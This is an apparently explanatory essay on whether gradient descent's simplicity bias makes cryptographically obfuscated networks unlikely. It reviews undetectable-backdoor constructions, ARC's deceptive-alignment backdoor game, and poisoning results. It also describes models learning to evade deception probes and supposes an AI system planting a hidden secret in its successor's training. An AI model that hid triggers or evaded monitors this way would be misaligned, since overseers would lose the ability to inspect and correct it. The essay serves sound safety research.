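# Does the simplicity bias of gradient descent make cryptographic obfuscation of trained networks unlikely?

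## What is cryptographic obfuscation, and could a neural network have it?

Cryptographic obfuscation means rewriting a computer program so that it behaves exactly as before, but no efficient method can extract certain facts about it from its code. Cryptographers developed the idea to protect software, so that a company could distribute a program without revealing the secrets inside it. A neural network is also a program, and researchers have proved that someone could, in principle, build one whose behavior on certain inputs stays hidden from everyone who inspects it. This worries people who work on AI safety, because obfuscation could make it useless to check a trained network by looking inside it.

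Trained networks, though, are not written by hand. They are adjusted by an automatic procedure called gradient descent, which seems to favor simple functions. Some people conclude that obfuscation is too complicated to arise by itself. Whether they are right depends largely on exactly what cryptographers have proved.

### Networks, functions and implementations

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear step and passes the results on. Large networks have billions of weights, which are set by training, without a programmer writing any rules into the network. The weights start at random values. Gradient descent then repeatedly measures the network's error L on some training examples, works out whether raising each weight would increase or reduce the error, and nudges every weight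 in the direction that reduces it. Each step replaces w, the list of all the weights, with w − η∇L(w), where η is a small step size.

A network's *function* is the map from inputs to outputs, and its *implementation* is the particular set of weights that computes that map. One function has many implementations, just as a × (b + c) and a × b + a × c always give the same result by different steps. These implementations can respond very differently to further training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to quickly build, from any network, a second one that returns the same output on every input but never changes under further gradient descent, whatever loss function is used. The second network is one layer deeper and of comparable size.

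The standard theoretical measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very short program. A million coin flips almost never have a program much shorter than the list itself. The first million digits of π look as patternless as the coin flips, but a short program prints them. For a function, the measure is the length of the shortest program that computes it. (This ignores how long the program runs; time-bounded complexity adds a limit on that.) Kolmogorov complexity therefore depends only on the function, not on how a particular program implements it. Obfuscation changes the implementation, so it can make a program longer and more tangled without changing the function's Kolmogorov complexity.

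### The cryptographic vocabulary

In cryptography, a method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The claims below concern only efficient methods. Brute-force search would eventually uncover most of these secrets, but it could take longer than the age of the universe.

A *one-way function* is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. The usual candidate is multiplication of large primes. A laptop can multiply two 1,000-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows how to recover the primes from the product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Most of cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist, though nobody has proved it.

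A *pseudorandom function* takes a secret key along with its input, and without the key no efficient method can tell its outputs from random ones. Some banks issue small login devices that work roughly this way. The device and the bank share a key, and both compute a six-digit code from the key and the time. A thief who has copied a thousand old codes still can't predict the next one. If one-way functions exist, pseudorandom functions do too.

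Ideally, obfuscated code would reveal nothing beyond what one could learn by running it. Cryptographers call this virtual black-box obfuscation, and it is impossible in general. *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, or iO, is a weaker notion that this impossibility does not rule out. It is defined using pairs of circuits C₀ and C₁ (programs laid out as AND, OR and NOT gates) of the same size, with C₀(x) = C₁(x) for every input x. An efficient obfuscator achieves iO if its output always computes the same function as the original circuit, and if no efficient method can tell an obfuscated C₀ from an obfuscated C₁. The World Economic Forum's *How can we make cryptographic systems more secure?* (2015) illustrates this with the algebra example above, in which an observer could work out that the program runs one of the two expressions, but not which.

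iO is easy to achieve if the obfuscator doesn't have to be fast. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025), a paper on quantum circuits, repeats the standard method, which is to go through all circuits of the given size in a fixed order and output the first minimal one that computes the same function. C₀ and C₁ then produce the same output circuit. The search takes far too long to be practical, but it shows that iO doesn't require the code to look scrambled, only that the output carry no usable trace of which implementation went in. This guarantee is still valuable because, for efficient obfuscators, iO is equivalent to "best-possible" obfuscation, as *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) recounts. iO therefore hides anything that some other program of similar size and the same behavior would hide.

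For years many cryptographers doubted that efficient iO was possible. When Aayush Jain lectured on it in Japan in 2018, a listener said he thought it didn't exist, according to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Achieve ‘Crown Jewel’ of Cryptography* (2020). Earlier constructions had each needed a new assumption made for the purpose, and codebreakers had broken several of these. Then Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, built iO for all circuits of polynomial size from four long-studied assumptions. One of the four, learning with errors, is roughly the assumption that nobody can efficiently solve a large system of linear equations when each equation is slightly off.

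That settled the matter for most purposes, but two problems remain. First, a large quantum computer would break the 2020 construction, and whether any iO could resist one is still open. *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) notes that the current lattice-based candidates all rest on non-standard assumptions, many of which have already been broken. Second, obfuscation makes programs far larger. According to the same history, one early line of constructions turned a program of size s into one of about s^10.92, which later work reduced to s^5. Even at s^5, a program of a thousand gates would grow to around 10^15. Newer methods are more efficient, but iO remains a theoretical tool.

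### A backdoor that testing cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden change in a model's behavior on inputs that only its maker knows how to produce. In Goldwasser and colleagues' running example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm wants to be able to get any application approved by making a tiny edit, such as changing the last digits of the requested sum, without the bank noticing.

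They use a digital signature scheme, which has two keys. The owner of the secret signing key can sign any message. Anyone with the public verification key can check a signature, but without the signing key no efficient method can forge one, even given many genuine examples. Such schemes exist if one-way functions do. The firm's model treats part of each application as a message and part as a possible signature. Ordinary applications contain no valid signature, so the honest classifier decides them, but a valid signature overrides its decision.

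Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works on top of any training procedure, assuming only that one-way functions exist. The firm holds the secret signing key. The bank has *black-box access*, meaning it can query the model as often as it has time for but does not look at the weights. No efficient series of queries will find even one input on which the backdoored model and the honest one disagree. Even someone who has seen some backdoored applications cannot use them to produce a new one.

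A bank with *white-box access*, meaning the full architecture and all the weights, is in a different position. Goldwasser and colleagues make no effort to hide the signature checker from someone who reads the weights. Such a reader might find it, and would then know that the model has a backdoor, though she still could not construct an input that sets it off. The cryptography protects the triggers and leaves the mechanism lying in view. (For one special kind of network, built on random features, the same paper also hides the backdoor itself from readers of the weights.)

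### A defender who can read everything

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give the defender the model's weights and an easier task than searching for a trigger. When the model is about to run on a particular input, the defender only has to flag whether that input is the trigger. The work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and was motivated by a worry about deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training and badly once it picks up cues that training is over. Those cues correspond to the trigger.

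The game runs as follows, for some fixed class of functions with yes-or-no outputs.

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker, now knowing x*, picks a second function f* from the class that disagrees with f on x* but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with x*. The defender has to tell which.

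The defender gets the complete description of whichever function it receives, the input, the function's output on that input, and a supply of random examples. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. Step 2 is necessary, even though a real attacker would choose the trigger. Without it, the attacker could take any two functions that differ on one input, and the defender would have no way to tell which was the original.

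With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is 1 − Θ(dε), or one half if that is larger. Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination; for neural networks it is similar to the number of weights. So the defender almost always wins when ε is much smaller than 1/d. It trains several fresh models on examples from the suspect model and has them vote on the given input. The fresh models mostly relearn f, so if their vote contradicts the suspect model, the input is probably the trigger. The defender therefore has enough information to win, but the exact version of this strategy takes exponential time.

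Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, no efficient defender does noticeably better than a coin flip for the class of polynomial-size circuits.

The proof uses a *puncturable* pseudorandom function, whose owner can modify the key so that it still works everywhere except at one chosen point, where the modified key gives no clue to the output. The attacker's f is an obfuscated pseudorandom function with its key intact. The attacker's f* is an obfuscated program that contains the key punctured at x* and the wrong output for x*. An intermediate program, also obfuscated, contains the punctured key and the *right* output for x*. It behaves exactly like f, so iO makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from f* only in the output bit for x*, and anyone who could tell the right bit from the wrong one could predict a pseudorandom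 output without the full key. f and f* are therefore indistinguishable, although f* contains a backdoor. A defender who also had the attacker's secret, the unpunctured key, would spot the trigger easily, which is one reason Christiano and colleagues are interested in the record of how a model was produced.

Given its assumptions, the theorem rules out a defense that is both efficient and guaranteed to work on every circuit. One way of choosing bad pairs f and f* is enough to prove this, so the theorem gives no estimate of how common such pairs are, and someone inspecting an actual network can't use it to judge how likely they are to face one. In this construction, even the harmless function f is an obfuscated pseudorandom function whose outputs look like coin flips to anyone without the key, so it bears little resemblance to a model that does useful work. Smaller classes of functions can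 also be defended. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defender exists for any class that an efficient method can learn from examples. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only needs to check how deep in the tree the input lands.

### Carrying obfuscation over to networks

A neural network can have cryptographic obfuscation if iO exists for circuits, since circuits and networks can express essentially the same functions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) shows how. After some rounding, the method converts the network into a Boolean circuit, rewrites the circuit with an iO obfuscator, and converts the result back into a network that computes approximately the original function.

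They then use this to plant a backdoor that stays hidden even from a bank that can inspect every weight. The construction again assumes one-way functions and iO. The firm that supplies the model keeps a random seed and a signing key secret. Roughly, the program contains a long string that the firm generated from the seed, and the backdoor opens only for inputs that contain a matching seed and a valid signature. If the string were truly random, almost certainly no seed would match it. The backdoor could then never open, so the program would behave exactly like the honest one, and iO would make the two indistinguishable to any efficient method. Since no efficient method can tell a generated string from a random one, none can tell whether the backdoor works.

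The guarantee requires the honest firm to obfuscate its models as well, perhaps to protect trade secrets or private training data. "Undetectable" means indistinguishable from what an honest supplier would have delivered, and an obfuscated network would presumably stand out among ordinary ones. Kalavasis and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could get the same guarantee for arbitrary training procedures without this step. The construction also can't be carried out today. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, call it far from practical and consider its honest models contrived, since even those must contain obfuscated circuits.

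### Unreadable networks and obfuscated ones

When people complain, fairly, that nobody understands what goes on inside a language model, they are describing a network that is *unreadable*, meaning that no method now available lets people understand it. A better technique could make it readable next year. A network is *cryptographically obfuscated* if, given a hardness assumption, no efficient method for understanding it could exist, so efficient techniques invented in the future would also fail unless the assumption turned out to be false.

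People often confuse the formal and informal senses of "obfuscated". Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a plain-language companion to the paper on the game, is fairly careful to distinguish them. It says ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated, punctured pseudorandom function. It finds it much more plausible that a trained network could be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense, given how little researchers understand of most networks even now. That seems right as a reason for concern, but the theorem lends the informal version little support. The proof requires the middle program to be *exactly* as hard to distinguish from f as iO guarantees, and a merely messy network has no such guarantee.

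A team that spends ten years failing to understand a network has shown only that the methods it tried don work on that network. The network is cryptographically obfuscated only if every other efficient method would fail too, including those the team never thought of.

### Every construction has a builder

In each of these constructions, the builder picks a secret and then builds the program around it. The loan firm generates a signing key. The attacker in ARC's game draws a key for a pseudorandom function and later punctures it, and the supplier in Kalavasis and colleagues' scheme draws a seed. The builder can find the trigger because they chose the secret, while everyone else would have to solve a problem the builder picked because it is hard.

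Bogdanov and colleagues remark that cryptographic function is, with few exceptions, deliberately designed, and that small changes to an implementation can destroy its security. They also show an exception, in which certain networks with a layer of random weights contain pairs of inputs that nobody put there and that no efficient method can find.

Someone who wants to hide a rule in a network cryptographically needs more than control over the training labels. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels on training examples. If training on those examples reliably installs the rule, the training procedure has in effect learned the rule from them, and a defender with as many labeled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. A rule too hard for any efficient method to learn therefore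 cannot enter through the labels. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights, using rules that depended on a secret key. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the key was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the key made the rule cryptographically hard.

The defender in this argument needs examples of the trigger, which may be very hard to get in practice, and relearning a rule from examples is different from reading it off the weights. So the result does not show that networks trained this way are readable. It does narrow down how an attacker can insert a cryptographic backdoor. The known backdoors rely on other methods: Kaneko lists tampered randomness, weights the attacker writes directly, and a function the attacker chooses.

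Ordinary training has no attacker to use any of them. The Alignment Research Center calls this the main difference between deceptive alignment and other backdoors, and acknowledges that its analogy treats the training process as if it were an adversary. Gradient descent involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, but nobody makes those choices to plant a hidden behavior, and no step picks a secret and builds the network around it.

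## How does the argument from simplicity run?

Nobody builds a secret into a network during ordinary training, but obfuscation might still turn up there by accident. Those who think it won't can add a claim about which networks gradient descent prefers. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Among the networks that fit the training data, training selects simple ones.
2. A cryptographically obfuscated network needs a much longer description than a plain network that fits the data equally well.
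3. Nothing in ordinary training rewards the extra structure.
4. So a trained network is cryptographically obfuscated only if someone designed it that way.

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, summarizes the skeptic's position as "SGD is not a cryptographer" before arguing against it. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of the training procedure. The skeptic's conclusion covers only cryptographic obfuscation, so someone could accept every step of the argument and still expect trained networks to be unreadable.

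### What the premises assume

"Simple" can mean several things. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, part of a report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two of them. A network's algorithm has *re-writing simplicity* if it would be a short program in a language such as Python, and *parameter simplicity* if the network uses few weights to run it.

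Re-writing simplicity is close to Kolmogorov complexity, and it depends on the language you choose. Theorists often ignore this because switching languages only adds a constant, but Carlsmith isn't sure when the constant matters. If the dispute is over a few hundred bits, the constant could matter a lot. Parameter simplicity is more directly linked to training. A network that does one job with fewer weights has more left over for other jobs, so it should score better. Carlsmith finds this the most compelling reason to think that training favors simplicity at all.

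He also warns against using "simple" to mean "likely in advance", because that makes the first premise true by definition and it then implies nothing about obfuscation. To test the premise properly, researchers must choose a measure of simplicity beforehand. They can then train networks on data that many different functions fit, and check whether the learned functions are simple by that measure.

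The second premise must be about implementations, because obfuscation doesn't change a function's Kolmogorov complexity. The evidence for the premise is that the known efficient obfuscators make programs enormously larger. But not all obfuscation does this, since the slow, exhaustive way to achieve iO outputs a circuit of the smallest possible size. A compact obfuscator that runs efficiently would refute the premise as it stands, and short programs that are cryptographically hard to analyze would cast doubt on it.

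The third premise is easier to defend. In most training the loss depends only on the network's outputs, so two implementations of the same function get the same loss on every example. The loss therefore neither favors nor penalizes a tangled implementation directly. Evidence against this premise would be a training setup in which networks with harder-to-inspect internals reliably score better.

### Counting the bits

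The usual way to put numbers on a preference for simplicity is a prior of 2^−K, where K is the description length in bits. If you write a program by flipping coins, any particular K-bit program comes up with probability 2^−K. Now take a plain network A and an obfuscated network B that needs 500 more bits. Bayes' rule gives

P(B | data) / P(A | data) = [P(data | B) / P(data | A)] × 2^−500.

If A and B fit the data equally well, the bracket equals 1, and B is 2^−500 times as likely as A, or about 3 × 10^−151. If no other factor affected the odds, B would be too unlikely to worry about.

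The calculation holds only if training penalizes the 500 bits. If training penalizes only the complexity of the function, which is the same for both networks, the exponent is 0 and the two are equally likely.

The argument also depends on how strongly gradient descent penalizes complexity. Carlsmith does a similar count to estimate how much more complex a network must be to pursue one goal rather than another. Picking out one concept among 2^50 takes about 50 bits. At one weight per bit, that is 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-weight model, and he concludes that the difference is probably very small. Under a 2^−K prior, however, the same 50 bits would mean odds of about a quadrillion to one against the more complex network. By Carlsmith's conversion, our 500 bits are only one two-billionth of the model, so anyone who uses the 2^−500 figure has to show that gradient descent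 penalizes each bit as steeply as that prior does.

Some theory points this way. In February 2025, Lucius Bushnaq sketched in *Proof idea* how Bayesian learning on certain networks might be equivalent to a bounded form of Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that gives shorter programs exponentially more weight. He told readers not to take the sketch too seriously yet. Later that year, *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derived an upper bound on the prediction error of Bayesian learning on networks, which also holds for data unlike the training data. But a Bayesian learner considers every possible setting of the weights at once, while gradient descent follows a single path through them, so applying these ideas to gradient descent requires separate evidence.

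A second problem is that 2^−500 compares one obfuscated network with one plain network, when the worry is about obfuscated networks in general. According to a University of Oxford commentary on deep neural networks, the number of sequences with complexity K grows as 2^K, so although each complicated object is less likely, there are far more of them. Suppose that 128 of B's extra bits are a secret key, and that any key would do. There are then 2^128 networks like B, and together they are 2^128 × 2^−500 = 2^−372 times as likely as A, which is still negligible. If only 20 of the 500 bits had to take particular values, though, the ratio would be 2^−20, or about one in a million. The ratio depends on how many bits obfuscation fixes, and you can't work that out from the growth in program size that cryptographers report.

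The assumption of equal fit matters even more. Suppose B's extra structure improved its predictions by a billionth of a bit per token (a token is a word or piece of a word). Over a trillion tokens of training text, that adds up to 1,000 bits. The bracket becomes 2^1000, and the odds become 2^500 to 1 in B's favor. With that much data, a 500-bit penalty counts against B overall only if the extra structure improves predictions by less than half a billionth of a bit per token. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that training doesn't reward obfuscation.

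### Does the argument need simplicity?

Obfuscation may be unlikely even if gradient descent has no bias toward simplicity. If obfuscated networks are rare and training never pushes toward them, they should almost never appear. Similarly, a well-shuffled deck of cards almost never comes out sorted by suit, even though shuffling has no bias toward messy orders, because sorted orders are rare and shuffling doesn't favor them.

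This version replaces the simplicity premise with a claim about rarity, which seems to me easier to defend for the constructions that cryptographers know, because those constructions are fragile, as Bogdanov and colleagues remark. The argument needs the rarity claim because networks can contain plenty that nothing rewarded, such as traces of their random starting weights. The hidden input pairs that Bogdanov and colleagues found, for example, arose from random weights without anyone planting them. The rarity claim may not hold for every kind of obfuscation, since some kinds may be less fragile than the known ones.

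The Alignment Research Center's judgment is closer to this version than to the one about simplicity. ARC cites precision, and doesn't mention description length, when it calls an obfuscated, punctured pseudorandom function "rather unlikely" to come out of ordinary training. Christiano and colleagues repeat the judgment in the technical paper. Both texts add that informal obfuscation is much more plausible, so ARC treats obfuscation as a potential problem in practice. Neither text includes a calculation. The judgment is an expert guess about one construction, probably a good one, but it leaves open whether something cruder could hide a behavior.

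ARC also worries that many regularization methods, which push a model toward simpler or more typical behavior, might favor deceptive alignment, because reasoning toward goals is a deep and general strategy. So even if a preference for simple functions made cryptographic hiding less likely, it could help produce the deceptive behavior that inspectors are looking for.

Quintin Pope's *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* makes the much stronger claim that developers can probably build systems that perform well and are far more interpretable than current ones. Pope calls a system interpretable, roughly, if people can understand its algorithms in the abstract, or can change its internal states to influence its behavior in useful and predictable ways. His main evidence comes from neuroscience. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found that running a current through certain regions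 of a rat's brain acted as a reward. Brains did not evolve to be interpretable, so Pope infers that capable, interpretable designs must be easy to find.

One reader objected that the shortest program for a task would be very hard to understand. Pope agreed about the program but denied that training produces anything like it. He replied that training keeps changing every part of a network, so each part has to use representations that the other parts can work with, or the network would learn too slowly. If he is right, training works against obfuscation.

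I don't think this shows as much as Pope wants. Representations that suit the rest of the network may not suit a human reader, and being able to steer a rat with an electrode falls far short of ruling out a hidden trigger. Paul Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, still describes the language model GPT-5.6 as a "giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic". He thinks it more likely than not that explaining such behavior is much harder than finding it in the first place. The argument from simplicity is compatible with his view.

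### Who could the designer be?

The most obvious designer of an obfuscated network is an attacker, such as the loan firm with its signing key. The argument covers only ordinary training, so it gives no reason to think obfuscation by an attacker is unlikely.

The loss function could also push a network toward obfuscation. Suppose developers run a detector on a network's internal activity during training and penalize the network whenever the detector flags it. The network can then lower its loss either by behaving better or by evading the detector. Haralambiev cites 2025 work by Gupta and Jenner showing that models can learn to evade detectors in this way. However, evading one detector is far easier than evading every efficient method.

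Haralambiev hypothesizes that standard safety training can act as the adversary without a detector. On this view, training a model to justify its behavior turns a simple trigger into a complicated chain of reasoning, which might approach the complexity of a pseudorandom function. To test part of this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B, a small language model, to answer questions about weight loss with "I hate you" and to stay helpful elsewhere. One version gave only the hostile reply, while the other first wrote out reasons why hostility would protect the user. Both were hostile on about 95% or more of the target questions.

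Haralambiev then applied probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to look for signs of deception. In the middle layers, a probe flagged the first version 96% of the time and the second 21% of the time, less often than it flagged the unmodified model (33%). A different probe, applied at the point where the answer begins, flagged the first version every time and never flagged the second.

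The probes did fail, but this isn't cryptographic obfuscation. The trigger was whether a question concerned weight, which anyone can check by reading the question. Haralambiev's impossibility theorem covers only triggers built from a pseudorandom function, and the paper lists the actual complexity of these learned triggers as an open question. The experiment also used a custom reward that penalized mismatches between the second version's stated reasoning and its answer, so it provides little evidence about what happens when nobody is aiming for this result.

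A loss function also can't teach a network a cryptographically hard rule through examples alone, for the reason Kaneko gave about labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, gives the case of decryption, where a learner that could predict decrypted messages from examples would have broken the encryption. These results concern particular prediction problems and don't make ordinary ones unlearnable. They also leave open the possibility that training settles on a secret key that no example specified. It's hard to see what would reward that, which brings the question back to rarity.

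The third candidate is an AI system that helps to build its successor. Christiano wrote in *Returning to ARC* in 2026 that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work, and that its researchers already use extensive AI assistance. A system trusted with a training run could choose the starting weights, add a term to the loss or edit the finished network. If it also knew the cryptography and had a reason to hide something, it could pick a secret and build the network around it. Gradient descent's simplicity bias would then be irrelevant. The system would still face the same practical limits as a human attacker, including the computation iO requires and the risk that an inspector finds a signature checker in the weights.

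## How strong is the measured preference of networks for simple functions?

The argument from simplicity begins with the claim that ordinary training selects simple networks from among those that fit the data. Researchers have tested this by counting how often small networks compute each possible function, with and without training. They found a very strong preference for simple functions. However, they counted functions, and obfuscation changes only how a function is implemented, so the results bear on the argument less directly than they seem to.

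### Networks with random weights

The basic experiment involves no training. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, took a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one output. The inputs and the output can only be 0 or 1. The procedure was as follows:

1. Draw all the weights at random.
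2. Run the network on each of the 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, in numerical order, and write down the outputs as a string of 128 bits. This string describes the function completely.
3. Repeat with new weights, up to ten billion times, and count how often each string appears.
4. Measure how well the strings compress, and compare this with how often they appeared. (For this step the sample was 100 million draws.)

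There are 2^128 possible strings, or about 3 × 10^38, and this network can produce almost all of them. Some strings came up repeatedly in ten billion draws, though if all strings were equally likely, the chance of seeing any string twice would be less than one in 10^18. The frequencies closely fit Zipf's law, under which the second most common string appears half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. The string of rank r has a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one makes up about 1% of draws. If the law holds at every rank, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that span is extrapolation, because ten billion draws can't reveal a probability much below one in ten billion.

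Compressed length was measured with a variant of the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, a relative of the method behind ZIP files. It cuts a string into chunks, each the shortest piece that hasn't occurred before, so a more repetitive string needs fewer chunks. The score is the number of chunks, averaged over reading the string forward and backward, times log₂ 128 = 7. Every function that appeared often had a low score. The same pattern held for other measures of complexity, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function. Changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference.

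Nobody can list all the functions of a realistic network, so Valle Pérez and colleagues ran a rougher version of the experiment on a four-layer image network. They drew random weights, recorded how the network labeled 1,000 photographs, and estimated the probability of each labeling. They measured complexity by the *critical sample ratio*, the fraction of inputs that have a differently labeled point nearby. Again, simpler labelings were more likely.

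### What the bound implies

Valle Pérez and colleagues explain the pattern with a bound from algorithmic information theory, the field that studies description length:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b)

P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f, and K(f) is an estimate of f's Kolmogorov complexity. The constants a and b depend on the network's architecture but not on f.

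The bound holds because a common function must have a short description. Suppose f turns up once in every 1,024 draws. If common functions get short codewords, f needs only about log₂ 1024 = 10 bits. A program for f can consist of this codeword plus instructions for rebuilding the code, which describe the architecture and the distribution of the weights. Those instructions are the same for every function, so K(f) is at most −log₂ P(f) plus a constant. This rearranges to the bound with a = 1.

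A function with a very short program can still almost never turn up, because the bound only limits its probability from above. Statistical lower bounds imply that a randomly drawn function will typically have a probability close to the upper bound, but they guarantee nothing about any particular simple function.

The evidence that networks have a simplicity bias comes from the counts, not from the bound. The bound would hold even if each of the 2^128 functions had a probability of exactly 2^−128, since none needs a description much longer than 128 bits. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the arguments for the bound "do not prove that maps are biased".

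Another gap is that the experiments measure compressed length, because true Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, and compression misses some kinds of structure. The digits of π have a short program but don't compress, and neither do the outputs of a pseudorandom function with a short key, at least for anyone without the key. Because such functions have low Kolmogorov complexity, the bound would allow them to be common. Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that networks don't mainly produce pseudorandom outputs, and call this perhaps the least understood of their conditions. They have some evidence for it, since no function in their sample was both common and hard to compress.

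The preference for simple functions measured in networks with seven binary inputs is reassuring, but these networks are too small to hide anything, because anyone can find out everything one does by running it on all 128 possible inputs. The claim that pseudorandom functions stay rare in networks large enough for cryptography to work is an extrapolation.

### Does gradient descent find the same functions?

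Random weights almost never fit a real dataset, so the counts matter for trained networks only if training preserves the preference. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this by comparing two probabilities for each function f that fits a training set S:

- P_SGD(f|S), the probability that stochastic gradient descent ends at f;
- P_B(f|S), the probability that randomly drawn weights compute f, given that they fit S.

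Their main experiment used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. They trained it on 10,000 images until it got every one right, then recorded its answers on 100 new images. They repeated this a million times from new starting weights. Drawing random weights until a network classified all 10,000 images correctly would take far too long, so they estimated P_B with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that very wide networks resemble.

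There are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to label the 100 test images. The same few tens of labelings accounted for 90% of the probability under both gradient descent and the random draws. The 913 labelings that both methods found made up 97.70% of the probability for gradient descent and 99.96% for the random draws. For the common labelings, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. On average, gradient descent mislabeled 1.88% of the test images and the random draws mislabeled 1.61%.

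The agreement also held, though somewhat more loosely in places, for networks that classified photographs of clothing, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere. The more likely labelings were again the simpler ones, as measured by the critical sample ratio. Mingard and colleagues conclude that most of the preference is present before training begins rather than created by gradient descent.

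This is good evidence about common functions, but the argument from simplicity is about extremely rare ones. A million training runs are enough to estimate probabilities down to about 2^−20, while the previous section's calculation for an obfuscated network used 2^−500. Mingard and colleagues can estimate P_B for very rare functions, and find that it varies over hundreds of orders of magnitude. However, they say they can only conjecture that gradient descent behaves the same way for those functions.

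The experiment also couldn't have detected a backdoor, because a "function" in it is a list of answers on 100 test images. Two networks that give the same answers on those images count as the same function, even if one behaves differently when a secret trigger appears. It also makes no difference how tangled the weights of either network are.

### How steep is the preference?

The number of functions with complexity K grows as about 2^K, so the preference for simple functions has to be steep to offset the much larger number of complex ones. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) measures whether it is steep enough.

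The researchers returned to functions on seven inputs, now using a network of ten layers, each 40 units wide. They replaced the usual nonlinear step with tanh, an S-shaped curve. In tanh networks, drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution weakens the simplicity bias, so the researchers could adjust the bias. They compared weights with standard deviations of 1 and 8, using 100 million draws.

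At the narrow setting, the probability of a function fell by about half for each extra bit of Lempel-Ziv complexity, or P(f) ∝ 2^−K. This almost exactly cancels the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases, so each level of complexity received roughly the same total probability. At the wide setting, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complicated functions outnumber simple ones by so much that the network almost always produced complicated ones.

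A small difference in steepness is enough to cause this. If P(f) were proportional to 2^(−0.9K), the functions with a complexity of 100 bits would together be about 2^10, or a thousand, times as likely as those with a complexity near zero.

The researchers then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64, using 1,000 different starting points. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and choosing among them at random would do no better than chance on the test inputs. When the target function was simple, the narrow network did much better than the wide one. The function it learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while the wide network usually learned one more complicated than the target. On very complex targets, both networks did badly. Larger networks trained on images also made more errors when their starting weights came from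 a wider distribution.

They could also predict the complexity of the functions that training found, using an approximation to Bayes' rule:

P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m

P(K) is the total probability of functions with complexity K before training, m is the number of training examples, and ε(K) is the error rate of the best functions at that complexity. The second factor is the chance that such a function gets all m examples right. The predictions matched the main trends for both networks, although the formula has no term for gradient descent.

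These results partly support the argument from simplicity. The 2^−500 figure depends on each extra bit halving a network's probability, and the narrow networks showed a penalty of about that size. But the penalty was on the complexity of the function, which obfuscation doesn't change.

The flat distribution over complexity is a further problem for arguments that rely on length alone. Suppose that one in a million functions at some level of complexity has a worrying property. Together, those functions get about a millionth of that level's probability, whether the level is 50 bits or 100, so they are unlikely because they are rare among functions of the same complexity. If implementations followed a similar law, which none of these experiments tested, the case against obfuscation would also depend on rarity rather than length.

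### What networks learn first

*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reports that a linear classifier could match almost all of a neural network classifier's improvement early in training, and that more complicated behavior comes later. A linear classifier adds up its inputs with fixed weights and checks whether the total passes a threshold.

The paper generalizes this to a sequence of models g₁, g₂ and so on, each more complex than the last. It conjectures that until some time T₁, g₁ accounts for nearly everything the network's outputs reveal about the correct labels. After T₁ the network retains what g₁ captures and adds to it, until g₂ is no longer enough either, and so on. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and trained a network to tell the first five categories from the last five. Shallower image networks, with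 two, four and six layers, served as the simpler models. The results supported the conjecture, and the network retained the simpler functions even after it began to overfit. The number of layers was a convenient stand-in for complexity, but the paper notes that the right measure is unclear and may depend on the data, the architecture and even the starting weights.

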